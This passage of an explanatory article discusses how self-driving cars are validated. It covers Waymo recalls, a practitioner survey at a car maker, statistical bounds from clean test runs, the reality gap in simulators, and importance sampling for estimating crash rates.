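The first recall concerns 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes. No collisions resulted. Eight of the cars did so between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Open testbeds already contain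 similar situations, such as the construction site without cones in Fail2Drive.

The second recall followed a collision in May. A car had stopped for a police officer's hand signal, but passing vehicles hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the system did not reliably retain the order to stop while the officer was hidden. The company finished installing an update on 6 November. As in the Uber crash, the system lost information it had already received. An open simulator could represent this situation, but the test would have to animate the officer's signal, hide the officer for a few seconds and check that the car remained stopped.

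### What recall records cannot show about simulators

None of these cases proves that an open testbed would have missed the fault. Uber and Waymo tested their systems in private simulators and did not release the software involved, so outside researchers could not run it in CARLA. The companies may also have seen some of these faults in simulation and underestimated how often they would occur.

Recall records also omit the faults that a company found and fixed before release. If simulation caught 990 faults and missed 10, only those 10 could lead to recalls, so the records can't be used to estimate the share of faults that simulation catches. The records also depend on whether anyone observes a fault. Cameras on Austin's school buses film passing cars, but there may be no witness when a car ignores a closed lane at night.

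### What engineers at one car maker think of academic methods

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at a large car maker about published methods for testing driving systems. The company is unnamed, but two of the paper's four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five rated them for importance on a five-point scale. The two highest-rated questions, with 4.4 points each, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The question of how to establish that a simulator is credible came next, with 4.2.

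The team screened 1,389 papers on the top two questions and kept 17. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. Twenty-one practitioners then commented on summaries of the papers.

They considered most of the methods relevant and already used some similar ones. They preferred scenarios based on real traffic or limited to plausible behaviour. They highly valued a method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit. They also took seriously an attack that uses a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours make a system miss people.

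Their main objections concerned realism and the work needed to adopt a method. They found the scenarios from MORLOT, the reinforcement-learning tool, hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They doubted that a real camera would ever record the pixel changes used in another attack. Some methods combine so many models that fitting them into the company's tools would take a lot of engineering. Many of the company's scenarios are recorded drives that its engineers cannot freely change, so a search program would have little to vary.

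These opinions come from people at one company who read or heard summaries and did not try the tools. They are still useful evidence of a mismatch, because the practitioners wanted to know when they had tested enough and nearly all the papers offered new ways to find failures.

### What 10,000 clean runs show

Statistics can answer part of the question about completeness. If a system fails in a share $p$ of drives, the chance that $n$ independent drives all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

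$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 drives without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300 drives. The true rate may be far lower, but a system that failed more often than the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 drives.

The rule requires tests that are independent and representative of real driving. Ten thousand laps of one easy road meet neither condition. The system must also stay the same. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and the company's records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian in autonomous mode. The rule would give an upper bound of about one such collision per 16,700 drives. But Uber was still developing the software, and human operators could take over to prevent a collision, so these drives were not 50,000 tests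 of one system. Waymo's clean encounters with school buses before August 2025 also could not reveal a fault introduced by that month's software.

### When the simulator misses some failures

Suppose the 10,000 clean runs took place in a simulator that reproduces only half of the failures that would occur on the road. The simulated failure rate is then half the real one, so a bound of 0.03% on the simulated rate becomes a bound of 0.06% on the real rate. If the simulator reproduces a share $s$ of real failures, the bound on the real rate after $n$ clean runs is $3/(sn)$.

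| Share of real failures shown | Bound after 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| All | 0.03% |
| Half | 0.06% |
| One tenth | 0.3% |
| One hundredth | 3% |
| None | No bound |

If nobody knows $s$, it could be close to zero, and the clean runs then put no useful limit on the real failure rate. More runs don't solve this, because the simulator may be unable to produce some real failures at all.

The share also has to weight each failure by how often it happens. A simulator might reproduce nine of a system's ten faults but miss the one that causes most of the failures. Matched tests on tracks have measured how often results transfer, but only for particular vehicles and scenarios. About 76% of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed try to reduce the reality gap. Reducing the gap probably raises $s$, but it doesn't show what $s$ is.

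Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose comparing failure rates on the road and in the simulator. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). The gap is too uncertain to meet their chosen standard, so they improve the simulator, which then gives 2.9% and passes. The simulator could still produce near misses unlike those on the road. The method works much better for near misses than for crashes. If neither set of tests contains a crash, both estimated rates are zero, and the match gives almost no information about the simulator.

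### How many miles without a death

NHTSA estimated that 1.20 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a driving system kills people no more often than this, a fleet would have to drive

$$\frac{3}{1.20/100{,}000{,}000}=250\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 395 million miles. (A crash can kill several people, so fatal crashes are slightly rarer than deaths, and a bound on them would take somewhat more driving.)

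Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The lower the human death rate, the more miles it takes to show that a system matches it. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires roughly a hundred deaths.

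The national rate is only a rough standard for a robotaxi because it includes crashes by drunk drivers, in old cars and on fast rural roads, while a robotaxi may drive mostly in cities. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing them takes far fewer miles, but a system with fewer minor crashes than human drivers will not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

### Recovering a rate from deliberately dangerous tests

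A search picks scenarios because they are dangerous, so the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. Importance sampling can recover a rate if the tester knows how much more often each scenario occurs in the tests than in real traffic. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ that favours danger, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

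Here $I_i$ is 1 if scenario $x_i$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and $p(x_i)$ is the scenario's probability in real traffic.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 0.1% of real encounters, but in 500 of a tester's 1,000 tests. The system fails 50 of the cut-in tests and none of the others, so the raw failure rate is 5%. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each failure is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate in real traffic is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.01%.

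That estimate can still be badly wrong, because by the 3/n rule, 500 ordinary tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary encounters, sixty times the estimate. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. Most searches also do not record the probability of choosing each scenario, so nobody can calculate the weights afterwards.

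Feng and colleagues (2023) applied the method to whole drives in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. The program learned only from the critical moments, not from the long stretches in which nothing happened. The team knew how much more likely it had made each manoeuvre, so it could weight the crashes accordingly and estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They reported that this took 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving than ordinary simulation.

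They also tested a physical car on tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimated crash rate still depends on how accurately their traffic model describes human drivers.

The car maker in the industry review already uses a related method called subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into more common steps. If one drive in ten comes within five metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within two metres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision, then one drive in 1,000 ends in a collision. The practitioners told Song and colleagues that such methods work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

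### When ordinary miles find more than chosen scenarios

Testing on chosen scenarios is not always better for lowering a failure rate, which is a different aim from estimating it. Zhao and colleagues show this with a simple model of a system with one fault, which its developers repair completely if any test reveals it.

The following numbers illustrate their argument. Engineers divide driving into 100 kinds of scenario and have time for 1,000 tests. They can run ten tests of each kind, or drive normally and test whichever scenarios arise. The fault causes failures in 10% of scenarios of one kind and in none of the other kinds.

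| | That kind is 0.1% of traffic | That kind is 20% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before testing | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance that ordinary driving finds the fault | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that ten tests of each kind find it | 65% | 65% |
| Average failure rate after ordinary driving and repair | 0.009% | Almost 0 |
| Average failure rate after chosen tests and repair | 0.003% | 0.7% |

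Chosen scenarios are better at finding faults in rare situations. If the fault is in a common situation, ordinary driving tests it about 200 times, while the chosen tests include it only ten times. A sensible test programme would therefore combine ordinary driving with chosen scenarios, or run more tests of common situations.

Counting faults is a poor way to compare the two methods, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds ten such faults may improve safety less than a road test that finds one fault in how the car handles everyday traffic.
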